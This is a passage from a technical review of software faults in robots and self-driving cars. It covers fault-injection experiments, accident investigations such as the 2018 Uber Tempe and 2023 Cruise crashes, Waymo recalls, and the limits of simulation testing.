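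The dangerous faults fell in only 68 of the 7,200 frames. In those frames, the software had typically just added a pedestrian to its list of objects, the car had just begun to brake, or the car was turning with no vehicle ahead to follow. In one of the three scenarios, no other vehicle shared the car's lane, and no single fault was dangerous. A random injection has less than a 1% chance of hitting one of these frames, and it must also change the right variable to a harmful value. Otherwise the software calculates a new command before the car has moved far, or the filters described earlier absorb the error.

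Jha and colleagues report no hazards in about 5,000 random experiments, but they found 460 among the 295,200 possible faults in the three scenarios. At that rate of 0.16%, 5,000 faults drawn evenly from the list should have produced about eight hazards. Many of the random experiments were of another kind, including the 2,400 bit flips in a different driving system on different roads. Some of the contrast between none and 460 therefore comes from the choice of faults rather than the Bayesian model. The model also predicts only one step ahead, so it could miss faults whose effects build up slowly.

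### One flipped bit per flight

Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *MAVFI*, ran a similar experiment on a simulated drone. In each of four environments, they made 100 normal flights and 300 in which they flipped a single bit once, as radiation or a voltage disturbance might. Of those 300 faults, 100 each were in perception, planning and control. They recorded whether the drone reached its destination and how long it took.

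| Environment | Success, no fault | Success, one flipped bit | Increase in longest flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, almost no obstacles | 100% | 97.3% | 74% |
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% | 74% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95% | 88.3% | 63% |
| Dense obstacles | 85% | 75.3% | 93% |

Most flights still succeeded, and faults more often caused a detour than a failure. In one flight, a fault during planning distorted the path. The drone carried on until it met an obstacle, and replanning from there made the flight 24.5% longer. The loss on the farm was small because a drone that strays there has many other routes to its goal.

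Hsiao and colleagues ran 100 flights with faults in each program in the sparse environment. Faults in the program that turns depth images into points, and in the one that builds a three-dimensional map from them, had almost no effect. The map divides space into small cells, and if a flipped bit marks an occupied cell as free, the cells around it still show the obstacle. The collision checker was the most sensitive part of perception, because a false alarm makes the drone replan. Faults in planning and control had larger effects, lengthening flights by up to 57% and cutting the success rate by up to 8%.

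With only a hundred flights per program, a success rate near 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a larger one. The results support the broad contrast between mapping and control, but they are too imprecise to rank the planners reliably.

*VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in Autoware, but the two teams overlap, so this is not fully independent confirmation. The paper measured the error propagation rate, the percentage of errors in an earlier program that change the software's final output. The rate was 20% for the program that steers along the planned path, and 71% and 80% for two small programs that filter and pass on its commands. It averaged 46.5% across the software, so slightly more than half the errors were masked.

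DriveFI found that only 1.9% of bit flips changed the final commands, about a twenty-fifth of the rate Wan and colleagues found. The two teams tested different systems and injected faults in different places. DriveFI injected them into instructions chosen at random from everything the graphics processor ran, which is probably mostly perception, while Wan and colleagues also targeted small programs near the end of the processing chain. A single "masking rate" (the share of faults that leave the final commands unchanged) would therefore mean very little for autonomous vehicles in general.

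A program's propagation rate also doesn't measure how often faults occur in it. Autoware's camera detector ran for 42 ms in each cycle, and the most sensitive program ran for less than 0.1 ms. Other things being equal, a random hardware fault is over 400 times more likely to hit the detector. The effect of a programming mistake doesn't depend on running time in this way, because a wrong sign in a very short program affects every command it sends.

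### Errors in what the car perceives

Losing track of an object for several seconds resembles the effect of a software bug more closely than a flipped bit does. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2025) corrupted the list of vehicles that perception passes to control. The simulated car had to cross a one-way street through gaps between five vehicles with right of way. The study ran 8,695 normal crossings and 9,661 with injected errors, all with ordinary sensor noise. The car collided in roughly 1% of the normal crossings and about 4% of those with injected errors.

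| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle goes undetected | 5.2 times |
| Part of the view is blind | 4.9 times |
| Detected positions are rotated around the car | 2.5 times |
| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| Perception data arrives late | 1.8 times |
| Distances are wrong by a constant proportion | 1.5 times (could be chance) |

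The effects varied widely around these averages within each type of fault. Rotating the detected positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by seven, but rotating them to the left had no clear effect, which Nascimento and colleagues attribute to the direction of the traffic. Hiding or inventing the first vehicle in the stream multiplied the odds by six, while doing the same to the third cut them to a quarter of normal. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect. An engineer who tested only the leftward rotation or the shorter delay would conclude that the car tolerates the fault.

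The second measure, the closest distance to another vehicle, is harder to trust. It fell by 1.6 m when errors had a 1% chance of occurring and by 1.8 m when they had a 50% chance. In half of the runs at 1%, the software made a single random draw at the start, so about 99% of those runs contained no error. Something other than the errors, perhaps the injection software itself, probably brought the vehicles closer. The collision odds followed the expected pattern: they stayed near normal at 1% and 5% and rose to 8.5 times normal at 50%.

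In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran the driving software on the kind of small computer a vehicle might carry, connected to a simulator. With 10% of camera frames lost, the success rate was 94% when the car followed another vehicle and 89% on a sharp bend, but only 55% when overtaking. The percentages are consistent with 240 runs for each combination. Flipped bits did the least damage in perception, more in planning and the most in control. Overtaking was especially sensitive to planning faults, and the sharp bend to control faults.

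### Learned models and position errors

The ranking of modules by fault tolerance can reverse when learned models do the planning. *CREATE* (2026) injected bit errors into robots that use a large language model to plan and a second network to control movement, and found the controller far more tolerant than the planner. The controller runs much more often, so a good output can soon replace a bad one. Unusually large values inside the language model also made its calculations sensitive to bit errors.

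Random and chosen faults differ even more in their effects on a network that turns images and instructions directly into arm movements. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that 300 random bit flips in such a network's stored weights did no harm in simulation, while three selected flips cut its success rate from 88% to zero.

End-to-end driving models also seem less predictable under disturbance. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), small changes to camera images often made an end-to-end model steer abruptly, while a system with separate perception and control got worse more gradually. The end-to-end model used a camera and the modular system used lidar, so the difference may not come from architecture alone. Failures also clustered on particular stretches of the route, a pattern that appeared only when a real vehicle drove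 it.

Few of these experiments corrupt the robot's estimate of its own position. *ERA* (2026) added random errors to the measured movement of a robot that searches for objects indoors, over 1,000 simulated runs. At the highest setting, the position estimate was off by an average of 0.96 m at the end of a run and the heading by 11.4°, yet the robot kept 95% of its normal 70% success rate. A sideways error of that size would put a typical car over the lane line. The errors were also random from step to step, whereas a wrong wheel diameter pushes the estimate the same way every time.

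### Comparison with the bug records

The injection results broadly agree with the record of real bugs in Apollo and Autoware. In the count by Garcia and colleagues, control bugs were the most likely to affect driving, followed by planning bugs and, far behind, perception bugs. Conventional software showed the same order of sensitivity in the bit-flip experiments.

Control is very sensitive to faults but had under 1% of the recorded bugs, so it is seldom their source. Planning has many bugs, and each has a high chance of affecting how the vehicle drives, which makes planning the strongest candidate for extra testing in a conventional driving system. Perception also has many bugs. It masks most brief errors, but the intersection experiment shows that it becomes dangerous when an object stays missing.

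The largest disagreement concerns localisation. Errors in state estimation caused most of the fly-aways in the drone bug records. Hsiao and colleagues did not inject faults into the programs that estimate position, so their ranking omits what may be the most dangerous part of a drone's software.

Which output is most sensitive to faults also depends on the measure. Jha and colleagues corrupted Apollo's outputs over many frames and counted the runs in which the car came closer to an obstacle, or strayed further from the lane centre, than in any normal run. This happened in 46% of runs with corrupted steering, the highest share for any output, and in 7% of runs with corrupted throttle. Among the single-frame faults that the Bayesian network selected as likely to cause a collision, throttle faults were the most common, at 24%.

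### How closely injected faults resemble bugs

Random bit flips are a poor imitation of programming mistakes. Suppose a drone's program stores a speed of 2.5 m/s as a standard 64-bit number. Flipping any one of 42 of those bits changes the speed by less than 1 mm/s. Flipping the sign bit turns it into −2.5, and flipping one of the exponent bits doubles it. Hsiao and colleagues found that flips in the sign and exponent bits did the most harm. A real sign error, like the one that reversed the Kobuki base, causes the same harmful change as flipping the sign bit.

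A flipped bit in a temporary result disappears when the program next calculates that result, but a bug remains. Bugs also tend to appear in unusual situations, where the robot may have less room to recover. Experiments with single random flips therefore probably understate the danger of bugs. Targeted injection has the opposite bias because it targets the worst moments, so DriveFI's 82% measures how well the tool selects faults, not how often faults cause accidents.

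The choice of corrupted values also matters. For quantities with no fixed limits, such as speed, Jha and colleagues only doubled or halved the value, because the driving software might have detected a larger change as an error. A bug can produce values of any size, including impossible ones that a simple check would reject.

Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposes using a hazard analysis to choose which faults to inject. If the analysis shows that the planner would be dangerous without data on the vehicle ahead, the experimenter deletes that vehicle from the perception system's messages for a set time. Shin also separates faults that change the steering or throttle from those that make the car break a safety rule, whereas a propagation rate counts both together. The proposal depends on the assumption that tests that catch simple artificial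 faults also catch complicated real ones. Researchers have confirmed this for ordinary software, but Shin considers it an open question for self-driving cars.

Mistakes injected into source code resemble real programming errors more closely than random bit flips do. *RoboDx* (2026) injects such mistakes into robot software, then runs hidden checks on the simulated robot's behaviour, mainly to test whether AI agents can diagnose the fault. Researchers could also use real bugs, such as those in ROBUST. They could run the same simulated mission with a real bug, an imitation of it and a random bit flip, and compare how often each changes the robot's motion.

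## Accidents, recalls and near misses in deployed robots

In fault-injection experiments, researchers deliberately introduce an error and measure its effect on the robot. Accident investigators instead trace an accident back to the error that caused it, usually through the robot's own logs. They publish detailed accounts for very few robots, mostly cars and aircraft, because government agencies investigate accidents involving both.

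### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data from Uber, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the software computed in the last seconds before the collision.

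| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
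| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car was travelling at about 20 m/s (45 mph), and its radar detected the pedestrian more than 100 m away. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her tracking history, and with it her velocity, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted more than a moment, the software predicted her path from the usual goal of that kind of object. For vehicles and bicycles, that goal was to travel along their lane, so the software predicted that she would move up the road beside the car, but she was walking across it.

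The software did not include crossing the road among the goals of pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only while it continued to classify the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

The rules for emergency braking delayed the car's response further. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning when the delay began. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision after that second, the car was designed to sound an alert and slow gently rather than brake hard to make the crash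 less severe.

Under these limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 20 m/s. Braking at a constant 7 m/s² would take 29 m, and the slow build-up adds about 13 m. The car covered those 42 m in 2.1 seconds, so it had to start braking 2.1 seconds before the impact, when the software was still predicting a bicycle riding along the next lane. The software recognised the collision course 0.9 seconds later, too late to stop the car within those limits.

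The car could brake harder, at an average of 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road, according to Tempe police. At 1.2 seconds before impact it had about 22 m left, and it needed about 21 m to stop from 19 m/s under full braking. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with the built-in system on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

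The wrong labels were probably learned-model errors. Discarding the history, leaving out people who cross between crosswalks and waiting a second before braking were design choices that the code carried out as written. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. In a count of accidents by probable cause, this one would therefore appear under human distraction.

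Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to treat crossing between crosswalks as a possible goal, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after removing the delay. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this result is weak evidence for how the software would perform at 45 mph, the speed the car had been driving in Tempe.

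### San Francisco, 2023: a harmful attempt to pull over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then drove on for about 6 m with her trapped underneath. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) released includes a partly redacted root-cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the report's several timelines into one.

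When the front bumper touched the pedestrian, the collision-detection program used the tracked object's position just before contact to determine which side of the car had been hit. She was so close to the car that the lidars detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the program recorded a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but the software instead made it pull over in the outermost lane.

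The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not classify the car's position as a place to stop. The car moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

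The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because of a software check designed for another purpose. Her body kept the wheels from turning at the same speed, and the software responded to the mismatch by stopping the car 8.8 seconds after the first contact. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 30 m. Remote operators had connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already moving.

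Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies, in ISO's sense, as well as coding mistakes. But the mislabelled lane edge, which Exponent lists as a contributing factor, was an error in the robot's map and therefore a bug. Exponent's finding on software holds only if map data does not count as software. The car wrongly detected a side impact because its sensors had a limited view of the area close to it. Letting a car move after a collision without asking a person first was a design choice, and probably the most important factor. If the car had waited for a remote operator, neither the map error nor the false side impact would have made it drag the pedestrian.

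A month later, Cruise recalled 950 cars. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), records the recall as a defect in the driving software. The same behaviour was therefore legally a software defect, although the technical investigation had found no software fault.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in the car's lane, would have been just early enough. The car issued its command about half a second later. No system reacts instantly, so a car that waited for her to land would have hit her. The Nissan had struck her 2.9 seconds before contact, in view of the Cruise car's cameras, so software that treated a collision in the next lane as a reason to brake would have had about two seconds to respond. Cruise's planner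 compared the paths of other road users with its own path but did not consider that they might collide with each other.

Exponent nevertheless concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own braking figure. Koopman points out that the car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was still walking across its lane, because it predicted she would clear the lane in time.

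### Mars, 2021: one lost image

Ingenuity, the small helicopter that NASA flew on Mars, had a much simpler fault on its sixth flight. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, describes what happened. The helicopter tracked its motion with an inertial sensor and corrected the sensor's drift 30 times a second using pictures from a downward-facing camera. For each picture, the software used the recorded time to predict where rocks and ripples should appear. It then used the difference between the predicted and actual positions of these features to correct its estimates of the helicopter's position, velocity and tilt.

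About 54 seconds into the sixth flight of NASA's Ingenuity helicopter on Mars, the software that delivers the navigation camera's images lost one, and every later image arrived with the wrong timestamp. If the timestamps were off by one image, the error was a thirtieth of a second. A helicopter flying at 4 m/s moves 13 cm in that time, and if it is also tilting at 20° a second, the camera's view of the ground 10 m below shifts by another 12 cm. The navigation software treated these differences as errors in its own estimate of the helicopter's motion and made unnecessary corrections.

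In steady flight, a constant timing error would cause a fairly constant offset. But each correction changed the helicopter's speed and tilt, which changed the apparent error, so the controller was probably correcting for changes that its own commands had caused. Ingenuity swung back and forth for the rest of the flight, tilting by more than 20°, with spikes in power use.

It still landed safely, within about 5 m of its target. Its engineers had designed the control system to stay stable despite substantial errors, including timing errors. The software also stopped using camera images in the last part of the descent, and the swinging stopped immediately. The engineers had designed it this way to keep the motion estimate smooth near the ground, so the protection against bad timestamps was unintended.

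This was a bug in the ordinary sense, because losing one picture should not change the timing of all later ones. Flight 72, which ended the mission, probably failed for a different reason. NASA considers the most likely cause to be too little surface texture for the camera to track, which would be a functional insufficiency rather than a bug.

### Oregon, 2024: drones that registered a landing in mid-air

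On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing a software upgrade on its MK30 delivery drone in Pendleton, Oregon. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, one drone cut power to all six propellers at a height of 66 m and fell. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 56 m. Faulty lidar readings had made the software register a landing, so it shut down the propellers. An ArduPilot bug described earlier caused the same kind of mid-air shutdown when a failed GPS made the autopilot register a crash.

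The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Amazon MK30 accident as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, according to the copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Amazon later paused its commercial service to deal with dust that could disturb the altitude sensors, a problem it had found in the Arizona desert.

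The immediate cause was probably a bug, since all these accounts involve a wrong altitude and the NTSB and Bloomberg both blame the update. A design choice may also have removed a safeguard. People familiar with the drone told Bloomberg that the previous model had a backup sensor that might have prevented the crashes. According to another reprint, SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, Amazon called the report misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors. Outsiders cannot judge which side is right without the flight software.

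The crashes, four minutes apart, illustrate a risk of operating several robots at once. Drones running the same software in the same conditions are likely to fail in the same way. In October 2025, two MK30s making deliveries in Arizona also hit the same crane, one shortly after the other.

### Waymo's recalls as a series

When a US company finds a safety defect in its vehicles, it has to file a recall with NHTSA and provide a remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update, which may not require a workshop visit. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, has filed a series of recalls.

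| Recall | Cars | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | two cars hit the same pickup truck while it was under tow at an odd angle |
| June 2024 | 672 | a car hit a utility pole in an alley |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | cars passed stopped school buses |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | cars drove into freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | cars entered closed freeway lanes |
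| November 2026 | 4,488 | cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals |

Waymo also filed a recall over flooded roads in 2026. The number of recalled cars grows tenfold across the table, mainly because the fleet grew. A software recall covers every car that runs the affected version, so the number shows how many cars were exposed to the problem, not how severe it was.

The earlier recalls in the table involve objects that the cars hit, while the later ones mostly involve closures, signals and instructions that the cars did not follow. Some of the causes also fall between modules. The towed truck case was a prediction error. Waymo said in its filing that the software mispredicted how the truck would move because the truck and the vehicle towing it pointed in different directions. The pole case combined a perception error with a gap in the map. The software had given the pole a low damage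 score, and the map had no hard edge between the pole and the road.

The June 2026 filing is less definite about the cause. TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026) reports that Waymo blamed "failing to recognize the construction zone", wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is a perception error, while recognising it and entering anyway to avoid another hazard is a planning error, and the two need different fixes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the cars had failed to recognise ramp closures as well as construction zones.

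### What the return of the freeway problem shows about checking a fix

Waymo's June recall followed one incident on 11 April, five in Phoenix on 19 April, and seven on 18 May, when cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving soon after the April incidents. As a longer-term fix, it planned a software update to detect construction zones better, recognise when a car was already inside one, and improve the car's response.

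The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California then banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

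The update may not have worked well enough, or it may have worked on the layouts Waymo had already seen and failed on new ones. A rolling roadblock uses moving police cars rather than the cones of a construction zone, so better cone detection would not help. The June recall also covered only cars with the fifth-generation driving system, while the November recalls include the sixth.

Any of these explanations could hold even if the fix had passed its tests. Suppose engineers replay all 13 spring incidents with the new software, and the car behaves correctly every time. Even if the 13 were independent random samples of closed lanes, software that failed at one closure in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. They were not independent, because 12 of them happened on two days, and cars with the same software probably met the same or similar layouts. They are also the cases the engineers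 were trying to fix, so passing them is weak evidence that the software can handle other closures.

Testing on new closures takes a lot of driving. If cars used to enter one in every 200 closed lanes they met, a company would need 600 encounters without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen at all, and 6,000 to show a tenfold improvement. It can collect many of these encounters in simulation, but only if the simulated closures vary as much as real ones.

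The current remedy for the freeway recall is to keep the cars off freeways. It is easy to check that this stops them from entering closed freeway lanes, but it removes freeway driving instead of repairing it. One of the two November recalls had no finished fix at the end of that month.

Zoox, the robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled its software because smoke might confuse its cars. Campbell (2026), in *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*, reported the recall in July 2026, soon after NHTSA had called on robotaxi companies to improve how their cars respond in emergencies. Smoke can hide objects from a camera and reflect a lidar's light, so in ISO's terms it is a triggering condition, like the spray mentioned earlier. It is also most likely to appear where emergency crews are working, so a rare weakness in perception could cause trouble where it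 does the most harm.

### Accidents per mile

Eight recalls in three years mean little without a comparison with human drivers. Rivers cites Waymo's figure that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers is better evidence than a list of incidents because it includes a baseline, but the figure is the company's own. The result depends on what counts as a serious crash and which human drivers count as comparable, since crash rates differ between cities and between city streets and freeways. The difference is 95%, so the cars would still have an advantage even if these choices introduced sizeable errors.

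The comparison also does not show whether California was right to find Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard. A car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody does not add to the count of serious crashes, even if workers were standing nearby. Waymo's low crash rate and California's finding can both be correct, because the crash rate averages over all driving, while the ban concerns one situation.

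Smaller fleets give much weaker evidence. The San Francisco crash was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. One event in that distance is consistent with a true rate between one in about 0.9 million miles and one in 200 million. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, covering roughly 560,000 miles, before the fatal crash. The company's records for the previous 18 months listed 37 crashes and incidents, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The test cars struck something in only two, a bollard and a parked car, and neither collision revealed the problem with pedestrians crossing between crosswalks.

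Amazon's drones have no usable rate. FLYING reports that they passed 100 deliveries in 2023 and that the company has published no update since.

### What the public record leaves out

All these accounts depend on code and data that the companies own. Uber gave the NTSB a full dataset and a playback of the crash, but other researchers cannot run the software to test a different explanation. Exponent worked from information that Cruise provided, and its published analysis has whole pages blacked out, including parts of the sections on planning and collision detection. Open-source bug records make the faulty line of code public, but often not the robot's behaviour.

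Companies can also omit facts from their reports. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, although more than 100 employees knew by the next morning. Cruise included the dragging in a report it filed a month after the crash. Anyone who studied only the first two reports would have recorded an unlucky collision in which the car braked.

Some official accident records are very brief. In February 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone at the Oregon test range struck a cart that testers had deliberately placed in its landing area. After coming to rest, it made an unplanned climb, started to oscillate and crashed. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) attributes the accident to the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle. It classifies one of its two findings as a personnel issue under "pilot", although no one was on board. The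 NTSB did not visit the site. The report does not explain the unplanned climb, which is the behaviour most likely to involve a software fault.

Near misses are the largest gap in the public record. In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone cut an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's garden in Waco, Texas. Amazon reported it and the US aviation regulator opened an inquiry, but the NTSB classed it as a "non-action event" and did not investigate. On the roads, NHTSA's inquiry into Cruise drew on two crash reports that the agency's rules required the company to file, and on two public reports of Cruise cars moving into crosswalks while people were in them. The crosswalk incidents came to light because members of the public had seen and shared them. A similar event that no witness reported would probably have stayed in the company's logs.

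Even less public information exists about failures in other robots. The NTSB does not investigate a warehouse robot that drives into a shelf, and the owner has little reason to publish the cause. The robots in this section drew scrutiny because of where they operate and what they hit, so they are not a representative sample of robots that fail.

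## How robots are tested before deployment, and what simulation finds

Before deploying a robot, developers can look for bugs by replaying recorded sensor data through part of its software, running the software in a simulator, or field testing the real robot in a place like the one where it will work.

Recorded sensor data is cheap to test with and contains real noise, but it doesn't react to the robot. If a new version of the planner turns left where the old one turned right, the recording still shows the view from the right-hand path. In a simulator, the surroundings respond to the robot, but only according to the physics and behaviour that somebody programmed. Field testing has neither limit, but it takes the most time and money, and the robot can hurt someone.

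### What developers report

*Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems* (Wienke and Wrede, 2017) reports a January 2015 survey that asked robot developers how often their systems failed. Of the 61 complete responses, 86% came from university researchers. One group of developers reported minutes to a few hours between failures, and another reported days to weeks. The survey could not explain the difference, but some developers may have worked on more mature robots or counted the hours when a robot stood idle.

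These developers rated hardware as the most frequent cause of failure, followed by high-level problems such as configuration and coordination between components. But when 21 of them described a typical bug, ten chose a basic programming mistake, such as a memory error. Wienke and Wrede suggest that developers notice such mistakes immediately and see them as routine work, not as system failures. The descriptions fit ROBUST better than the ratings do, because general programming mistakes were the largest class there.

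Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems*, interviewed 12 practitioners but excluded two whose work did not involve robotics. Field testing was common among the rest. One interviewee ran field tests once or twice a week, and another learned only in the field that some hardware sent wrong sensor data at −30 °C. Testing can also be dangerous. In one case, a robot arm moved unexpectedly and hit a tester's knee. Few interviewees used simulation for testing, and only one ran simulated tests automatically. Five thought simulators were not realistic enough.

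A survey by some of the same researchers seems to contradict this. Afzal, Katz and colleagues, in *Simulation for Robotics Test Automation*, questioned 82 robot developers in November 2019 and found that 84% had used simulation for testing. Much of the difference arises because the survey counted trying out new code by hand in a simulator as testing, and the interviews did not. All 82 respondents had also used a simulator for some purpose, so the survey may have attracted people who already valued simulation.

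Simulation tests are often hard to automate. Of the 69 developers who tested in simulation, 42 had tried to automate their tests, and 33 of those had difficulty. One had to plug a physical display into a server before the simulator would run. Others struggled with the cost of renting graphics processors or with simulators that crashed.

An automated simulation suite can catch bugs that manual runs miss, because it rechecks features that worked before, while a developer running a simulation by hand checks the feature they have just changed. Few of the ROBUST fixes came with a test that such a suite could rerun.

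Research on robot testing has focused more on simulation than on real-world or unit tests. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) covers 247 papers on robot testing, of which 43 are about simulation, 13 about real-world testing and three about unit tests, which check one small piece of code. A test for the Kobuki reversal would have been a unit test.

### The test oracle problem

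A test needs an input and an expected outcome, and for a robot the expected outcome can be hard to state. Afzal and colleagues give the example of a robot that stops 5 cm from its target. Because sensors and motors are never exact, somebody has to decide whether 5 cm counts as arriving.

When a robot fails to reach its goal in a test, it is hard to tell whether the planner has a bug or the goal is unreachable. Suppose a warehouse robot has two minutes to go through a doorway to a shelf, but it doesn't move. If the robot is 0.6 m wide and must keep 0.1 m from each wall, it needs 0.8 m, so a planner that rejects a 0.75 m doorway is working correctly. A test that checks only the time fails the robot whether or not the planner has a bug. But if the tester dismisses every such failure as an unreachable goal, a bug that makes all obstacles look 10 cm wider will go unnoticed.

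A separate program could check whether a path exists. It would need the robot's width and the required clearance, and if it reads them from the planner's configuration file, it will repeat any mistake in that file.

Safety rules are easier to check because they apply whatever the robot is doing. Chur and colleagues give the example of a restaurant robot whose requirements include never exceeding 0.8 m/s. A test can check that limit without specifying the correct path to a table. However, a robot that never moves passes every test of this kind, so testers also need some measure of progress.

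Testing is sometimes difficult because the correct result is hard to measure. One developer interviewed in 2020 wanted to test a camera that tracked one vehicle's motion relative to another, but found that an independent measurement to compare it with would be extremely expensive. A simulator has an advantage here because it always has the true position of every object.

### Reproducing real bugs in simulation

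In October 2016 the ExoMars lander crashed on Mars after its software registered a landing while it was still several kilometres up. Investigators later recreated the conditions in simulation, and the simulated lander crashed too. The simulator could therefore have exposed the fault before launch if somebody had simulated those conditions.

Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, asked how often this is true of ordinary bugs. They cite Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who examined 33 bugs in academic software for outdoor navigation and found that many could be triggered with only a crude simulation of the surroundings. For their own study, which is separate from ROBUST, they collected 228 fixed bugs from ArduPilot's controllers for drones, planes and ground vehicles. Two researchers judged what it would take to trigger each one.

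| What the bug needs | Bugs | Share of 228 |
|---|---|---|
| A particular configuration | 81 | 36% |
| Something in the environment, such as wind, an obstacle or an unreliable sensor | 22 | 10% |
| Two or more events at the same time | 13 | 6% |
| Physical hardware | 10 | 4% |

The last three rows cover at most 45 bugs, since a bug can appear in more than one row. At least 183 bugs (80%) therefore need no special hardware, environment or timing. Four of the ten hardware bugs involved only the robot's lights and sounds.

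This is strong evidence that a simulator can reproduce most of ArduPilot's recorded bugs, but weaker evidence that it would have found them. More than a third of the bugs appear only in certain configurations, and 20 independent on/off options allow over a million combinations. A tester also has to recognise the failure. Only six of the 228 bugs were known or likely to crash the program, while 205 changed how the vehicle behaved, so a test that detects only program crashes would miss nearly all of the bugs.

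The sample may also favour easy bugs, as other collections of fixed bugs do. For many of these bugs, it is unclear whether they were first found in the field or in a simulator, and any found in a simulator would be reproducible there. The researchers also mainly read the code and its history, and ran the faulty version only in some cases. They warn that ArduPilot has a fairly simple control loop and that more complex robots may have bugs that are harder to simulate.

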